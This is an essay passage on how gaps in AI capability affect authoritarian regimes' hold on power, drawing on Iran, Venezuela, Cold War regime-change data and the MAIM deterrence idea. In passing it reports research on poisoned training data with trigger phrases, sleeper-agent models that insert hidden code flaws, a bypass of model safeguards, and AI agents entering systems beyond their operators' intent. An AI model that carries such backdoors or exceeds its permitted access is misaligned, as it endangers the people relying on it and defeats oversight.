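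A model built at home can still contain backdoors planted by a foreign state. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. A leading state could post such documents where it expects a rival to collect training data, though a useful backdoor would be harder to plant than one that produces gibberish. Imported chips could also contain backdoors. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over possible backdoors in its H20 chips, and Nvidia denied that there were any.

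Running an open-weight model costs far less. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state would need tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars to set up its own machines to run one for government work. A model on an isolated network can't send data out, but its answers could still do harm. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and code with a hidden flaw when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. If a ministry used a model like this to repair its software, the model might add flaws that an intruder could later use.

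Beijing could also stop its companies from publishing their best models. A regime that relies on those models would keep the versions it already had but fall further behind every month.

Buying a complete service from China, with cameras, servers and technicians, gets a regime working AI sooner, but it also gives China a view of the regime's police work. In 2018, the French newspaper Le Monde reported that computers in the African Union's headquarters, which China had built and equipped, had been sending data to Shanghai every night for five years. China and the African Union both denied it. A regime might accept this risk because it fears the United States more, but its safety would then depend on China's continued goodwill. If Beijing and Washington ever reached a settlement, China could give up the regime's secrets as part of the deal.

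A regime that rents AI from a company in the leading state gets the best models but has the least control. The company can see what its customers ask. Anthropic, for example, published an account of the methods of Chinese spies who used Claude in 2025. The leading state can also stop the company from serving them. On 12 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner, inside or outside the United States, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that somebody had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities.

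Anthropic had no quick way to sort customers by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Businesses in allied countries lost access in the middle of their work. On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. Fable, the more widely used model, returned to foreign customers on 1 July with tighter safeguards. As of August, Mythos was otherwise open only to approved American institutions. The legal power behind the order remains. A separate executive order in June set up a permanent process for reviewing frontier models before release.

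If the United States would do this to its allies, a government it regards as hostile can hardly rely on an American model. The order also gave friendlier governments a reason to seek alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski compare it to satellite navigation, where the mere possibility of Washington denying access to GPS helped persuade Europe and China to build their own systems.

### Threatening to hit back

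Deterrence can protect a regime even if its computers are easy to break into, because it makes the leading state less willing to interfere. The regime has to convince the leading state that interfering would provoke a response whose harm outweighs any gain.

The regime might respond with a cyberattack of its own. In February 2024, American agencies warned that Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon had hidden in the networks of power, water and transport companies in the United States, in some cases for at least five years. The hackers had shown little interest in ordinary spying, and the agencies concluded that they were preparing to cause disruption in a crisis. A lead in AI doesn't remove this threat while American companies are slow to patch their systems. An open society with most of its economy online may have more to lose from an exchange of such attacks than the regime it is trying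 to weaken.

Fear of escalation has restrained the United States before. After Russia interfered in the 2016 American election, US officials considered launching cyberattacks on Russian infrastructure and releasing material that would embarrass Vladimir Putin. President Obama instead imposed sanctions and expelled diplomats. The Washington Post reported that his administration had held back before the vote partly because it feared Russia might tamper with the voting itself.

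A regime with nuclear weapons can threaten far worse retaliation than one without them, and some states have explicitly tied nuclear use to threats against their leadership. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of the country's nuclear forces. Russia's published doctrine allows nuclear use if an attack on important state or military sites would disrupt its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

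Nobody would believe such a threat over a stolen police file, because carrying it out could destroy the regime that made it. China has spied on American wiretaps and Iran has hacked cameras in Israel, even though the United States has nuclear weapons and Israel is widely believed to have them. In the SEAL mission, the United States also took considerable risks to spy on a nuclear-armed ruler. The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in 1965 that nuclear weapons can even make smaller conflicts more likely, because each side trusts the other not to let them grow into a nuclear war.

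A regime's threat to use nuclear weapons becomes more believable as the regime comes closer to falling. Iran had no nuclear weapons when American and Israeli strikes killed its supreme leader, and no state has tried the same with North Korea's Kim Jong Un. This comparison suggests that nuclear weapons deter such attacks, but they may not be the only reason North Korea has avoided one, since it also has artillery within range of Seoul and an alliance with China.

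Deterrence is least reliable when a regime can't tell what an intruder is doing. Some of the satellites and command networks that a military uses for ordinary operations also serve its nuclear forces. A foreign agency might enter one to read messages, and the regime's engineers might mistake the intrusion for the first step in disabling its missiles. AI agents increase this danger if they enter systems their operators didn't intend them to, as several did during tests in 2026. A cautious leading state would therefore keep its agents well away from anything that might be connected to nuclear command, even if it were confident they could enter unnoticed.

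## Does penetrating a regime bring it down?

A regime can make itself harder to penetrate, but few regimes can keep everyone out. Israel had access to Tehran's cameras and phone networks for years, and used them to kill Iran's supreme leader. It is less clear that such access can bring down a regime. Governments tried to overthrow each other from within long before AI, and their record is a baseline for judging what better intrusion might add.

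### American covert operations in the Cold War

The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke built the fullest list of American attempts at regime change for her book *Covert Regime Change* (2018). She looked for government documents showing that the United States had actively tried to replace a foreign government in secret, and left out coups it only knew about beforehand, such as the one in Greece in 1967. She found 64 covert attempts and six open ones between 1947 and 1989, but said on the podcast Book Club with Jeffrey Sachs that she had probably missed some.

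O'Rourke counted an attempt as a success if the people the United States backed came to power during the operation. By that measure 25 of the 64 covert attempts succeeded, or 39%, compared with four of the six open ones. The rate depended heavily on the method:

| Method | Attempts | US-backed side took power |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly helping a party in an election | 16 | 12 |
| Sponsoring a coup | 13 | 9 |
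| Promoting democracy in an authoritarian state | 8 | 4 |
| Supporting dissidents or separatists | 35 | 4 |
| Assassinating the leader | 3 | 0 |

The attempts add up to more than 64 because some operations used several methods.

The upper rows overstate the CIA's influence, because O'Rourke's measure doesn't account for whether the same people would have won anyway. In several cases they probably would have. In France, Italy and Japan, the parties the CIA paid were already ahead in the polls, and Poland's Solidarity movement had more than nine million members before American money reached it.

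Supporting dissidents was the most common method and nearly always failed. A weak opposition needs a lot of weapons and money to beat a strong government, and the more a foreign state sends, the harder it is to hide. Each new recruit also raises the risk of infiltration. Herbert Weisshart, a CIA officer who worked on several of these operations, estimated a 50% chance that security forces had infiltrated an anti-Soviet cell of ten people. If every member adds the same independent risk, a group of 30 has a one in eight chance of having no infiltrators, and a group of 100 has about one in a thousand.

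The kind of government mattered as much as the method. Operations succeeded about 70% of the time against American allies, 43% against non-aligned states and 10% against Soviet allies. Democracies were easier to change than dictatorships, partly because outsiders can sway elections. Three of the six coups against authoritarian governments succeeded, but all six targeted military or personal dictatorships rather than single-party states like China. By 1952, State Department planners had concluded that police methods in Eastern Europe, which relied on paper files and informers, were so effective that organised resistance there had become almost impossible.

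A leading state that wanted to undermine China or Iran would therefore start from something like the 10% figure. AI might improve on it by easing the trade-off between size and secrecy. A thousand AI agents don't need a training camp, and the secret police can't arrest one and turn it into an informer. But the operation would still need people in the country who could take over the government. They would run the same risk as Weisshart's cells, or a higher one if the regime uses its own AI to search for them.

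Ryan Grauer, one of O'Rourke's reviewers in Rovner, Grauer and colleagues (2021), *Roundtable 13-3*, finds it hard to square the fact that the United States kept trying with her view that leaders weighed costs and benefits rationally. O'Rourke answers that leaders believed secrecy reduced the chance of success somewhat and the cost enormously, so even an operation that would probably fail seemed worth trying. If she's right, cheaper operations should lead to more attempts even if the success rate doesn't change. Maschmeyer (2021), in *Why Cyber War Is Subversive, and How that Limits its Strategic Value*, expects this of hacking, which he thinks leaders will find almost irresistible however little it achieves.

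Governments that survived an attempt were also considerably more likely than similar states to get into a military dispute with the United States over the next ten years, and their countries were more likely to suffer a civil war or a mass killing. The attempts may not have caused these outcomes, since Washington may have picked targets that were already heading for trouble. Still, the findings are a reason to doubt that a leading state can keep trying, with little harm, until an attempt succeeds.

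### What happened after rulers fell

Alexander Downes, another political scientist, studied what happens after a foreign state removes another country's leader, openly or secretly. His book *Catastrophic Success* (2021) covers about 120 such cases between 1816 and 2008. Some interveners replaced only the leader, while others also built new institutions or restored a government that had lost power. Germany, Italy and Japan after the Second World War are the famous successes, but PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, summarizes Downes's typical case as early success followed by long-term difficulty.

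More than 40% of the countries had a civil war within ten years, according to an earlier essay by Downes, Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn’t Work*. That figure alone doesn't show that the intervention caused the war, since outsiders often step into countries that are already unstable. Downes therefore also traces how it might do so. Responsible Statecraft's *No way around it, all regime change policies are bound to crash* (2021) describes his two mechanisms:

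- The defeated army may break up. Its soldiers go home or into the countryside with their weapons and training, and some of them become the core of an insurgency. Downes thinks this had already happened in Iraq in 2003 before the American administrator, Paul Bremer, formally disbanded the army.
- The new leader has two masters. If he does what the foreign sponsor wants, his own people may overthrow him, and if he does what they want, the sponsor may abandon him.

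The second problem is worst when the outsider replaces only the leader, which is the most common kind of intervention and the most likely to fail. Downes and O'Rourke report in their essay *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela* that nearly half of all leaders imposed from outside later lose power by force.

These mechanisms apply to AI as well. If a leading state's AI agents wiped out a regime's police files, payroll and command network in one night, they would leave several hundred thousand armed men without pay or orders. The more completely an attack destroys domestic control, the closer it comes to creating the conditions Downes found in Iraq. A more limited operation that left the army intact and installed a friendly general would avoid this danger but face the problem of two masters.

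Removing a dictator doesn't usually produce a democracy either. According to a Harvard Belfer Center summary of Downes's research, poor, weak states look like the easiest targets but are the least likely to become democratic afterwards.

### Manipulation, erosion and overthrow

Maschmeyer's trilemma explains why hackers struggle to be fast, forceful and in control at once. In *A new and better quiet option* (2023), he names three strategies for pursuing political aims through subversion: manipulation, erosion and overthrow. He concludes that cyber operations can carry out only erosion.

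Manipulation steers a government's decisions while leaving it in office. In April 1972, the West German chancellor, Willy Brandt, survived a vote to replace him because his opponent fell two votes short. One opposition member, Julius Steiner, later said he had taken 50,000 marks, and the former head of East Germany's foreign intelligence service confirmed that the service had paid Steiner. East Germany wanted Brandt to stay because he was making treaties with the Soviet bloc.

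Overthrow replaces the government, as when the CIA and Britain's MI6 helped depose Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, in August 1953. Their first attempt failed and the Shah fled the country, but three days later crowds and army units took over Tehran.

Erosion makes a state weaker without deciding who runs it or what it does. The NotPetya malware did this to Ukraine's economy.

What an outsider can achieve depends on what it controls. Steiner had a vote in parliament, and the officers in Tehran had tanks. Someone who breaks into a server can read, alter or destroy what is on it, but can't use it to cast a vote or surround a palace. Malware can reach half a million machines, far more than any network of spies. Maschmeyer accepts that cyber operations have this advantage in scale, but thinks they can influence a narrower range of things.

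Jennifer Ewbank, who ran the CIA's digital directorate until 2024, thinks he underrates a trade-off. In Ewbank (2025), *Subversion*, a review of his later book, she writes that a state at war often has to choose between using its access to break something and keeping it to go on listening. Hackers who seem to be doing little may have chosen to listen. That is a fair objection to reading too much into quiet networks in Ukraine, and the Tehran case supports it, because Israel left the cameras there running for years. But listening doesn't overthrow a regime either, and in Tehran the information was useful because aircraft were ready to act on it.

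AI could weaken Maschmeyer's distinction. If ministers come to rely on a model for advice, an intruder who alters the model can influence policy, which is manipulation by purely technical means. AI personas might also befriend and recruit officers in large numbers, a job that once needed human spies. No public case shows either method changing what a government did.

### Iran in 2026

Iran is the most severe test so far, because the regime was unpopular and its rivals had deep access to its systems and controlled its airspace.

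The protests that began in December 2025 ended in January, after security forces had killed thousands of people. On 28 February, American and Israeli aircraft struck hundreds of targets and killed Khamenei. President Trump told Iranians in a video that it was time to "seize control of your destiny" (Fortune, 2026). He also demanded that the security forces lay down their arms or "face certain death", according to the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington. Messages sent through a hacked prayer app also urged soldiers to lay down their arms, but in gentler terms.

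Dan Caine, America's most senior general, said that cyber and space operations had disrupted Iran's communications and sensors so that it couldn't see what was happening or respond effectively. Uren notes that officials rarely admit so much. He thinks this dominance was useful "only for a few hours".

Surprise is more likely than an intelligence advantage to last only a few hours. The attackers had years to prepare for the first morning, and the regime was never again so unprepared. A coup or mutiny caused by confusion at the top would most likely have come in those first hours or the next few days, when Iran had no supreme leader and many commanders had just died, but no large unit changed sides.

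Under Iran's constitution, a council of the president, the chief justice and a senior cleric takes over the leader's powers until the Assembly of Experts chooses a successor. Israel tried to stop the Assembly from meeting, but it chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba in the second week of the war. The political scientist Drezner, in *Good Tactics Do Not Add Up to a Strategy on Iran*, cites a Reuters report that the CIA had judged before the attack that Khamenei could be replaced if he died. Drezner argues that killing the leader does less in Iran than it would in a dictatorship that depends on one person, because the Iranian state, though cruel, has had more than four decades to build institutions.

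The government kept control of its ministries. While Israel went on killing senior officials, the courts and police arrested people accused of passing information to the enemy and hanged men convicted over the January protests. After a ceasefire in April, officials had the ordinary disputes of a working government, over restoring the internet in May and over Starlink by October.

Downes and O'Rourke explained in late 2025 why bombing rarely brings a government down, and their account fits Iran with one large exception. They observed that the United States had never removed a foreign leader through air power alone. In theory, air strikes can kill the leader, cut him off from his army, or prompt a coup or uprising. They thought the first two were difficult because heads of state are hard to find and modern communications are hard to cut. Officers seldom stage a coup while fighting a foreign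 enemy, and civilians can't easily protest while sheltering from bombs.

The exception is finding the leader, which Israel's intelligence made possible. The attackers also did some of the cutting off, at least on the first day. But neither the coup nor the uprising happened. So better intrusion removed the technical obstacles on their list and left the political ones largely in place. *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, similarly judges cyber operations critical to preparing the attack but not decisive on their own.

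### Venezuela

The other case of 2026 came eight weeks earlier and looks at first like a success. The United States had already tried to remove Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In 2019, it recognised the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as president and backed an uprising, but the army refused to defect. In 2020, about 60 Venezuelan dissidents and a few American contractors tried to land by sea and capture him, but his forces quickly stopped them. In the second half of 2025, the Trump administration doubled the bounty on Maduro to $50 million and sent 10,000 troops to the region.

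On 3 January 2026, American special forces seized Maduro in Caracas and took him to New York to stand trial. Part of the city lost power during the raid. Uren reports that cyber operations caused the blackout, and Trump hinted as much when he credited "a certain expertise" for turning off the lights. American aircraft were also bombing targets around the capital that night, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the blackout was due to hackers. Either way, it lasted long enough to help troops who were already on their way but would have achieved little without them, which is what Maschmeyer would predict of a well-prepared operation.

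The operation involved more than 150 aircraft. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that the American military had used Anthropic's model Claude in it, through the software company Palantir, but the newspaper didn't establish what Claude was used for.

Two days after the raid, Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took office as acting president. His party still held the ministries, the courts and the security services. Neither María Corina Machado, the opposition's real leader, nor Edmundo González, its candidate in the 2024 election, took power. By the opposition's count, González had won more than twice as many votes as Maduro. By the end of January, the legislature had passed a law opening the oil industry further to private companies, as Washington wanted.

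The United States removed Maduro, but the people who had watched, policed and imprisoned Venezuelans under him mostly kept their jobs. It then used threats and offers to influence those who remained. DW includes Venezuela in a list of American regime changes, which is reasonable in the everyday sense, but in Maschmeyer's terms the result is closest to manipulation, except that the United States acted openly and sent in helicopters. What it gained is uncertain. Downes and O'Rourke recount that Maduro had offered in 2025 to open all Venezuela's oil and gold projects to American companies, before Trump walked away from the talks.

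Rodríguez faces the problem of two masters acutely, because she has to satisfy both a government that has shown it can abduct a president and the generals who could remove her. In comments to CNN that Defense Priorities republished, Downes warned that an immediate success can become a long-term failure, citing Iran. The Shah whom the CIA helped in 1953 ruled for another 25 years before a revolution produced the present regime. Less than a year after the raid on Caracas, nobody can know whether Venezuela will also become a long-term failure.

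Bocconi University sees the two operations as a new American model for removing a rival head of state without a full invasion. Drezner thinks it was foolish to apply the Venezuelan example to Iran, which could fire missiles back and had a much more solid state. In both cases, though, the leader was gone within hours and his subordinates went on governing.

### What else was at work

Neither case isolates the effect of AI. Israel also had informants, decades of files and an air force, and the United States had troops on the ground in Caracas. Israel might still have found Khamenei without the software that searched Tehran's cameras, and without aircraft even the best software would only have located him.

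The bombing that relied on this intelligence also made an uprising harder. A campaign that only copied files, exposed corrupt officials and kept people online would not have given the regime a war to rally its officers around, and people could have gathered without fear of air strikes. Iran in 2026 is therefore a hard test of whether penetration and bombing together topple a regime, but a rather poor test of penetration alone.

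The US aim also changed. According to Bocconi, Trump first called regime change the main goal, but his secretaries of defence and state later played it down. A government that wants a weaker Iran may be content to leave the regime in place.

Local politics mattered in both countries. In O'Rourke's theory, a state attempts regime change only where it sees a plausible alternative government. Iran's opposition had not agreed on one. Some wanted the Shah's son back, others wanted a republic, and several ethnic minorities had parties with their own demands. Venezuela had a ready alternative, but Washington chose to deal with the people who already commanded the army. That makes sense if its main fear was that the army would break up.

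Ordinary people can have the same fear. An Iranian who hates the regime may still prefer it to a civil war, having seen what happened in Iraq, Libya and Syria. Downes's figure of more than 40% suggests that this fear is reasonable. It also helps the regime, and outside information doesn't remove it, because a better-informed person may be more afraid of what comes next.

The systems used in these operations were also much less capable than those Amodei's argument assumes. According to published accounts, Israel used its files on bodyguards to find their employers, not to win the guards over. So nobody has yet seen what would happen if an AI used such knowledge to approach thousands of officers individually.

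A simple calculation shows how much Iran's survival should change anyone's mind. It assumes that a regime like Iran's has a 10% chance of falling within a year of a serious foreign attempt to topple it, which is the rate for Soviet allies in O'Rourke's data. The comparison is loose because her cases were covert and this was a war. A sceptic thinks deep penetration leaves the chance at 10%, a moderate believer thinks it raises the chance to 30%, and a strong believer thinks it raises the chance to 90%.

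The sceptic gave survival a 90% chance and the moderate believer gave it 70%. Someone who began by thinking these two equally likely to be right should now favour the sceptic by only 56 to 44. If they began with even odds between the sceptic and the strong believer, who gave survival a 10% chance, they should now favour the sceptic by 90 to 10. One regime's survival is therefore good evidence against the claim that whoever gets inside a government can bring it down, but almost no evidence against the claim that getting inside helps. Five such survivals in a row would move the odds between the sceptic and the moderate believer to about 78 to 22.

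### Strength or delayed collapse

People who think the Iranian regime is strong can point out that it filled its vacancies and that its security forces obeyed their new commanders. On this reading, the regime held together because the January killings had shown officers that the leadership would use any amount of force, the war gave them an enemy to fight, and the regime's institutions kept working. The regime may even have come out tougher, since its surviving leaders now know that it can replace those killed during a war.

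The war may instead have only postponed the regime's fall. An opposition that can't gather under bombardment may gather later, when people begin to ask who is to blame for the deaths and lost income. NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days in 1999, but Slobodan Milošević stayed in power until October 2000, about 16 months after the bombing stopped. He fell when he tried to deny that he had lost an election and the police mostly declined to defend him. By that comparison, Iran's regime in December 2026 is still well within the period when it could fall.

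Iraq is a contrary case, because Saddam Hussein stayed in power for 12 years after his defeat in 1991. Serbia held elections that the opposition could win, and the opposition had a single candidate and a national movement, Otpor, to defend the result. Saddam allowed none of this. Iran looks more like Iraq in these respects. It holds elections, but unelected clerics decide who may stand, and its opposition is divided.

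The quarrel over the internet in May fits both readings. Officials who argue in public and take each other to court may be losing the unity that keeps a regime in power. But the dispute ended with a government decision that the losing side accepted, as disputes do in a working state. And if Kuran is right that people under a dictatorship hide what they think, a regime close to collapse can look much the same from outside as one that will last for decades.

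## When does a regime's hold at home depend on how far its AI lags?

Iran's regime was unpopular and deeply penetrated, but it was still in power in December 2026. A regime with the same AI but less reliable soldiers, or with more of its records online, might have fallen. A short formula can show when a lag in AI would determine whether a regime falls. The formula is only an illustration, since nobody has measured its quantities and all the numbers below are invented.

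### A formula for holding on

A regime keeps its hold at home as long as

K(1 − e·d) > P + e·s

- K is the regime's own capacity for control, including its cameras, its censors and the people who carry out its orders.
- P is domestic pressure, from the public and from rivals within the elite.
- e is exposure, the share a foreign state can reach, from 0 to 1.
- d is the share of the exposed control that the foreign state can disable, also from 0 to 1.
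- s is the pressure the foreign state could add if it could reach everyone.

The left side is the control the regime keeps after foreign interference. If an outsider can reach 60% of the regime's control and disable half of what it reaches, the regime loses 30%. The right side is the pressure the regime has to withstand. It includes only part of s, because a message or a promise of help works only on people who receive it.

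A regime's hold at home depends on the absolute capability of its AI, not on how far it lags behind the leader's. The best evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared government contracts for facial-recognition AI with records of local unrest since the early 2010s. Local governments bought more of the software after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest even though the software was primitive by 2026 standards.

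The AI gap between the two states matters for d and s, though probably more for d. More capable models did far better in the hacking tests but only slightly better in the persuasion experiments. How much pressure a foreign state can add probably depends more on what it promises or threatens than on its AI.

If e is zero, both terms that contain d and s disappear, and the condition becomes K > P. The size of the leading state's lead then makes no difference, and only the regime's own people could bring it down.

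The gap does matter to a regime with e = 0.6:

| Situation | K | P | e | d | s | Control left | Pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected, small gap | 100 | 60 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 20 | 82 | 72 | Holds |
| Connected, larger gap | 100 | 60 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 40 | 64 | 84 | Falls |
| Isolated, larger gap | 90 | 70 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 40 | 84.6 | 74 | Holds |

Between the top two rows, the regime falls only because its rival's AI has improved. The police are as capable as before and the public is no angrier. In the bottom row, the regime survives by cutting its exposure. Doing so weakens police work, because its databases no longer connect, and leaves the population poorer and angrier.

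Multiplying out the formula and collecting the terms that contain e gives the highest exposure a regime can survive:

e < (K − P) / (K·d + s)

The top of the fraction is the regime's margin at home, and the bottom is the harm a foreign state could do if it could reach everything. The connected regime can tolerate up to 80% exposure with the small gap, but only 40% with the larger one. Isolating itself reduces the regime's margin to 20, which lowers the limit to 21%. If it had isolated itself but cut its exposure only to 30%, it would still have fallen.

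The formula also suggests that a popular government can keep control at home even if its AI lags. With the larger gap, a regime with K = 100 can tolerate an exposure of 80% if P is 20, but only 5% if P is 95.

### What the formula leaves out

The model treats control as a single quantity, although a list of informers is far more useful to an intruder than a thousand traffic cameras. It also leaves out how people influence each other. In Granovetter's towns, changing one person's threshold decided whether one person protested or 100 did, and soldiers can change sides in the same way. A real regime might therefore lose most of K in an afternoon without any change in its AI or its rival's.

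Foreign pressure could even be negative if an attack makes people rally round their government, with s at −10 instead of 40. The connected regime would then withstand the larger gap, with 64 against 54, despite losing more than a third of its control. Something like this may have happened in Iran.

The formula also leaves out how long damage lasts. A six-hour blackout and the permanent loss of a police archive might have the same d, but the regime can wait out the blackout. It doesn't cover bombs and soldiers, which need no access to a regime's networks, or whether the leading state would risk retaliation to use the access it has.

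The table shows the losses from isolation as a one-time amount, but in practice the quantities keep changing in response to one another. A regime can weaken itself at home by defending against foreigners, and the methods it uses to control its own people can also give foreigners access.

### Isolation slows growth

Suppose the isolated regime in the table loses two points of K each year as its technology ages, and gains one point of P as its people fall further behind their neighbours. After three years it still holds, with K at 79 and P at 77. After four years it falls, with K at 77 and P at 78, although the foreign state has done nothing new.

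Iran's 88-day shutdown showed the short-term cost of isolation. North Korea is the extreme case of isolation over decades. South Korea's central bank puts North Korea's income per person at roughly a thirtieth of the South's, though central planning and foreign sanctions also contribute to the gap.

There is less evidence on AI development. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) notes that repression is well known to harm innovation, and that censorship and surveillance can harm it too. A researcher who can't read foreign papers or download a new open-weight model will probably fall behind, which widens the gap the regime was trying to close.

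But surveillance can also help AI companies by giving them customers and data. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese companies with police contracts for facial recognition went on to develop more new software, including for commercial customers. China has filtered its internet for decades and is still only months behind the United States in AI. It filters what most citizens read while its companies trade and do research abroad, so the damage to AI probably depends on whether a regime isolates its engineers as well as its public.

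### Fear of spies

Penetration can also change how a regime treats its own people. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and from the next day state media announced arrests almost daily. Police said they had arrested 21,000 "suspects" by 12 August, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026). The report found that the authorities had mainly targeted social media users who criticised the war or called for an end to it.

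Some of those punished as spies could hardly have been active at the time. Three Kurdish men whom Iran executed that June for collaborating with Israel had been arrested in 2022 and 2023. Their trials, held by video link, had lasted a few minutes. Officials called Bahá'ís spies for Israel, and the authorities questioned at least 35 Jews about contact with relatives there.

In October, parliament passed a law that made espionage punishable by death but didn't define espionage. The law also covers people who send pictures to foreign media or own a Starlink terminal. People who are too frightened to own a terminal are harder for a foreign state to reach, so the law may reduce exposure to foreign influence as well as dissent.

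Human rights groups counted 1,639 executions in Iran in 2025, 68% more than the year before. The 222 in October were the most in any month for at least 25 years. Mai Sato, the UN's independent expert on human rights in Iran, said that "external aggression has fuelled deeper internal repression", according to UN News' *Iran* (2025). The timing gives her claim some support, but executions had been rising since 2021, almost half of those in 2025 were for drug offences, and only 3% were for vague security charges.

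The pattern recurred with the next war. Amnesty International counted at least 6,000 arbitrary arrests between 28 February and late May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran arrested at least 6,000 people since war began* (2026).

It is unclear whether such repression makes a regime safer. The crackdown of summer 2025 did not prevent the protests that began that December and spread to all 31 provinces. But an economic crisis set off those protests, and the regime crushed them.

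Repression can also distract a regime from real spies. A source told Middle East Eye that Iran's security services had concentrated on dissidents and unveiled women instead of foreign agents, some of whom had probably risen through the system unnoticed. He also blamed the overlapping duties of rival agencies. If he is right, a regime that responds to infiltration by arresting its critics may remain as vulnerable to spies as before.

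Members of the Revolutionary Guards had begun to suspect one another. Iran International's *Iran’s top brass grappling with distrust after June war* (2025) relayed a Telegraph report that officers were trying hard to prove their innocence. Analysts thought the paranoia might make the force's response to a crisis less coherent. That same month, President Masoud Pezeshkian warned that Iran could "turn on itself" if the supreme leader came to harm.

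Israel killed the supreme leader three months later, and the security forces kept obeying orders. Suspicion may even have helped keep them obedient at first, since an officer who fears being accused of treason has good reason to look loyal. It may do more damage over several years if officers become afraid to report bad news or speak to colleagues.

A purge can protect a ruler from his own generals even as it weakens his country against foreign enemies. Joseph Stalin's purge of the Red Army is the best-known example. In 1937 his police accused Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky and other commanders of spying for Germany, and over the next two years three of the country's five marshals were shot or died in custody. The army then fought badly against Finland in the winter of 1939, but nobody at home was left to challenge Stalin.

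A leading state could try to provoke a purge by planting false evidence that it had recruited a general. AI makes the necessary messages and bank records easier to forge convincingly. The outcome would be hard to control, because the regime might imprison a general who would have refused to fire on a crowd.

Iran has yet to repair its intelligence service. An Israeli strike killed the intelligence minister, Esmail Khatib, on 18 March 2026, and the government had not named a permanent successor more than eight months later. Parliament's speaker said in late November that the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, had ordered an overhaul of the intelligence ministry, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran's supreme leader orders intelligence ministry overhaul* (2026).

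The attacking side can lose experienced people too. In August, the head of the Mossad reportedly dismissed the chiefs of its Intelligence Directorate and its Iran Division. *Israel fires top intelligence officials as Iran ramps up spy network* (Eyal, 2026) links the dismissals to a dispute over who was to blame for the failure to topple the regime.

### Police who can all fail at once

A ruler who no longer trusts his officers may want to replace them with AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains that this would make his hold on power depend less on anybody's loyalty, because police and soldiers can refuse orders, overthrow a government or stand aside while others do.

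But automation can make a regime's forces fail all at once. Suppose a regime has 100 police units and needs 60 of them to put down an uprising. If each unit has an independent 20% chance of refusing, 20 will refuse on average, but the chance that more than 40 refuse is about one in a million. Now suppose that one AI model runs all 100 units and a foreign state has a 5% chance of subverting it. The average number of failures drops from 20 to five, but the chance of losing too many units to put down the uprising rises to 5%, because all 100 would fail together.

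Officers watch what other officers do, so human units don't decide independently whether to obey. The Romanian army changed sides within a day in 1989. The real chance of a mass refusal is therefore much higher than one in a million, but a foreign state can't cause one by altering a file.

The regime could divide the units among unrelated models, but using two would make matters worse. Losing either would leave only 50 units, and the chance of losing at least one is almost 10%. With three models, the regime could lose one and still have about 67 units, and the chance of losing two or more is 0.7%. That calculation assumes the models don't share a flaw, but they might if the regime built all three from the same open-weight model or ran them on the same hacked servers.

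No foreign state is publicly known to have turned automated police against a government. The closest real example was an accident involving ordinary software. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide with a faulty update, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. An intruder who controlled the updates to a regime's police robots could deliberately cause a similar failure and choose when it happened.

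*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, even without a foreign intruder. A regime can deter an officer from treason by threatening to punish him, but an AI agent has none of the motives that make such threats work, so the regime would be left punishing human scapegoats. The paper also predicts that automation will create more redundant and disaffected citizens, which would raise P in the formula.

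The claim about threats is convincing, but a regime would test and monitor its machines as well as threaten people, and it could keep armed men in reserve. Keeping that reserve would erase much of the saving, since the men would have to be numerous and loyal.

### Sabotaging the rival's AI

A regime that can't bear the cost of isolation might try to stop the gap from growing. If it could keep its rival at the small gap in the table, it would hold on without disconnecting anything. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe where this leads in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their argument has four steps:

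- A state that alone possessed superintelligence could probably dominate all others, and might even be able to neutralise their nuclear weapons.
- No rival could rely on its promise not to do so.
- Frontier AI projects are easy to damage. They need huge data centres, which are hard to hide or bury, and chips from a fragile supply chain.
- Rivals will therefore sabotage any project that seems about to produce such an advantage, and fear of sabotage should discourage states from starting one.

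They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy. The sabotage could escalate from secret tampering with a model's training to open cyberattacks and finally missile strikes on data centres. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on damaging the project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The paper's clearest trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers.

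For a lagging regime, the argument is about its own survival. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. The leading state, too, could use sabotage to keep its rival behind, as it does in AI 2027.

The main criticism is that states can't see each other's progress well enough. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that a spy agency can count chips and data centres but may miss better algorithms, which also drive progress. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although China's AI industry was already a priority for their spies. The work is also spread over many laboratories, and a breakthrough might come too quickly for anyone to react.

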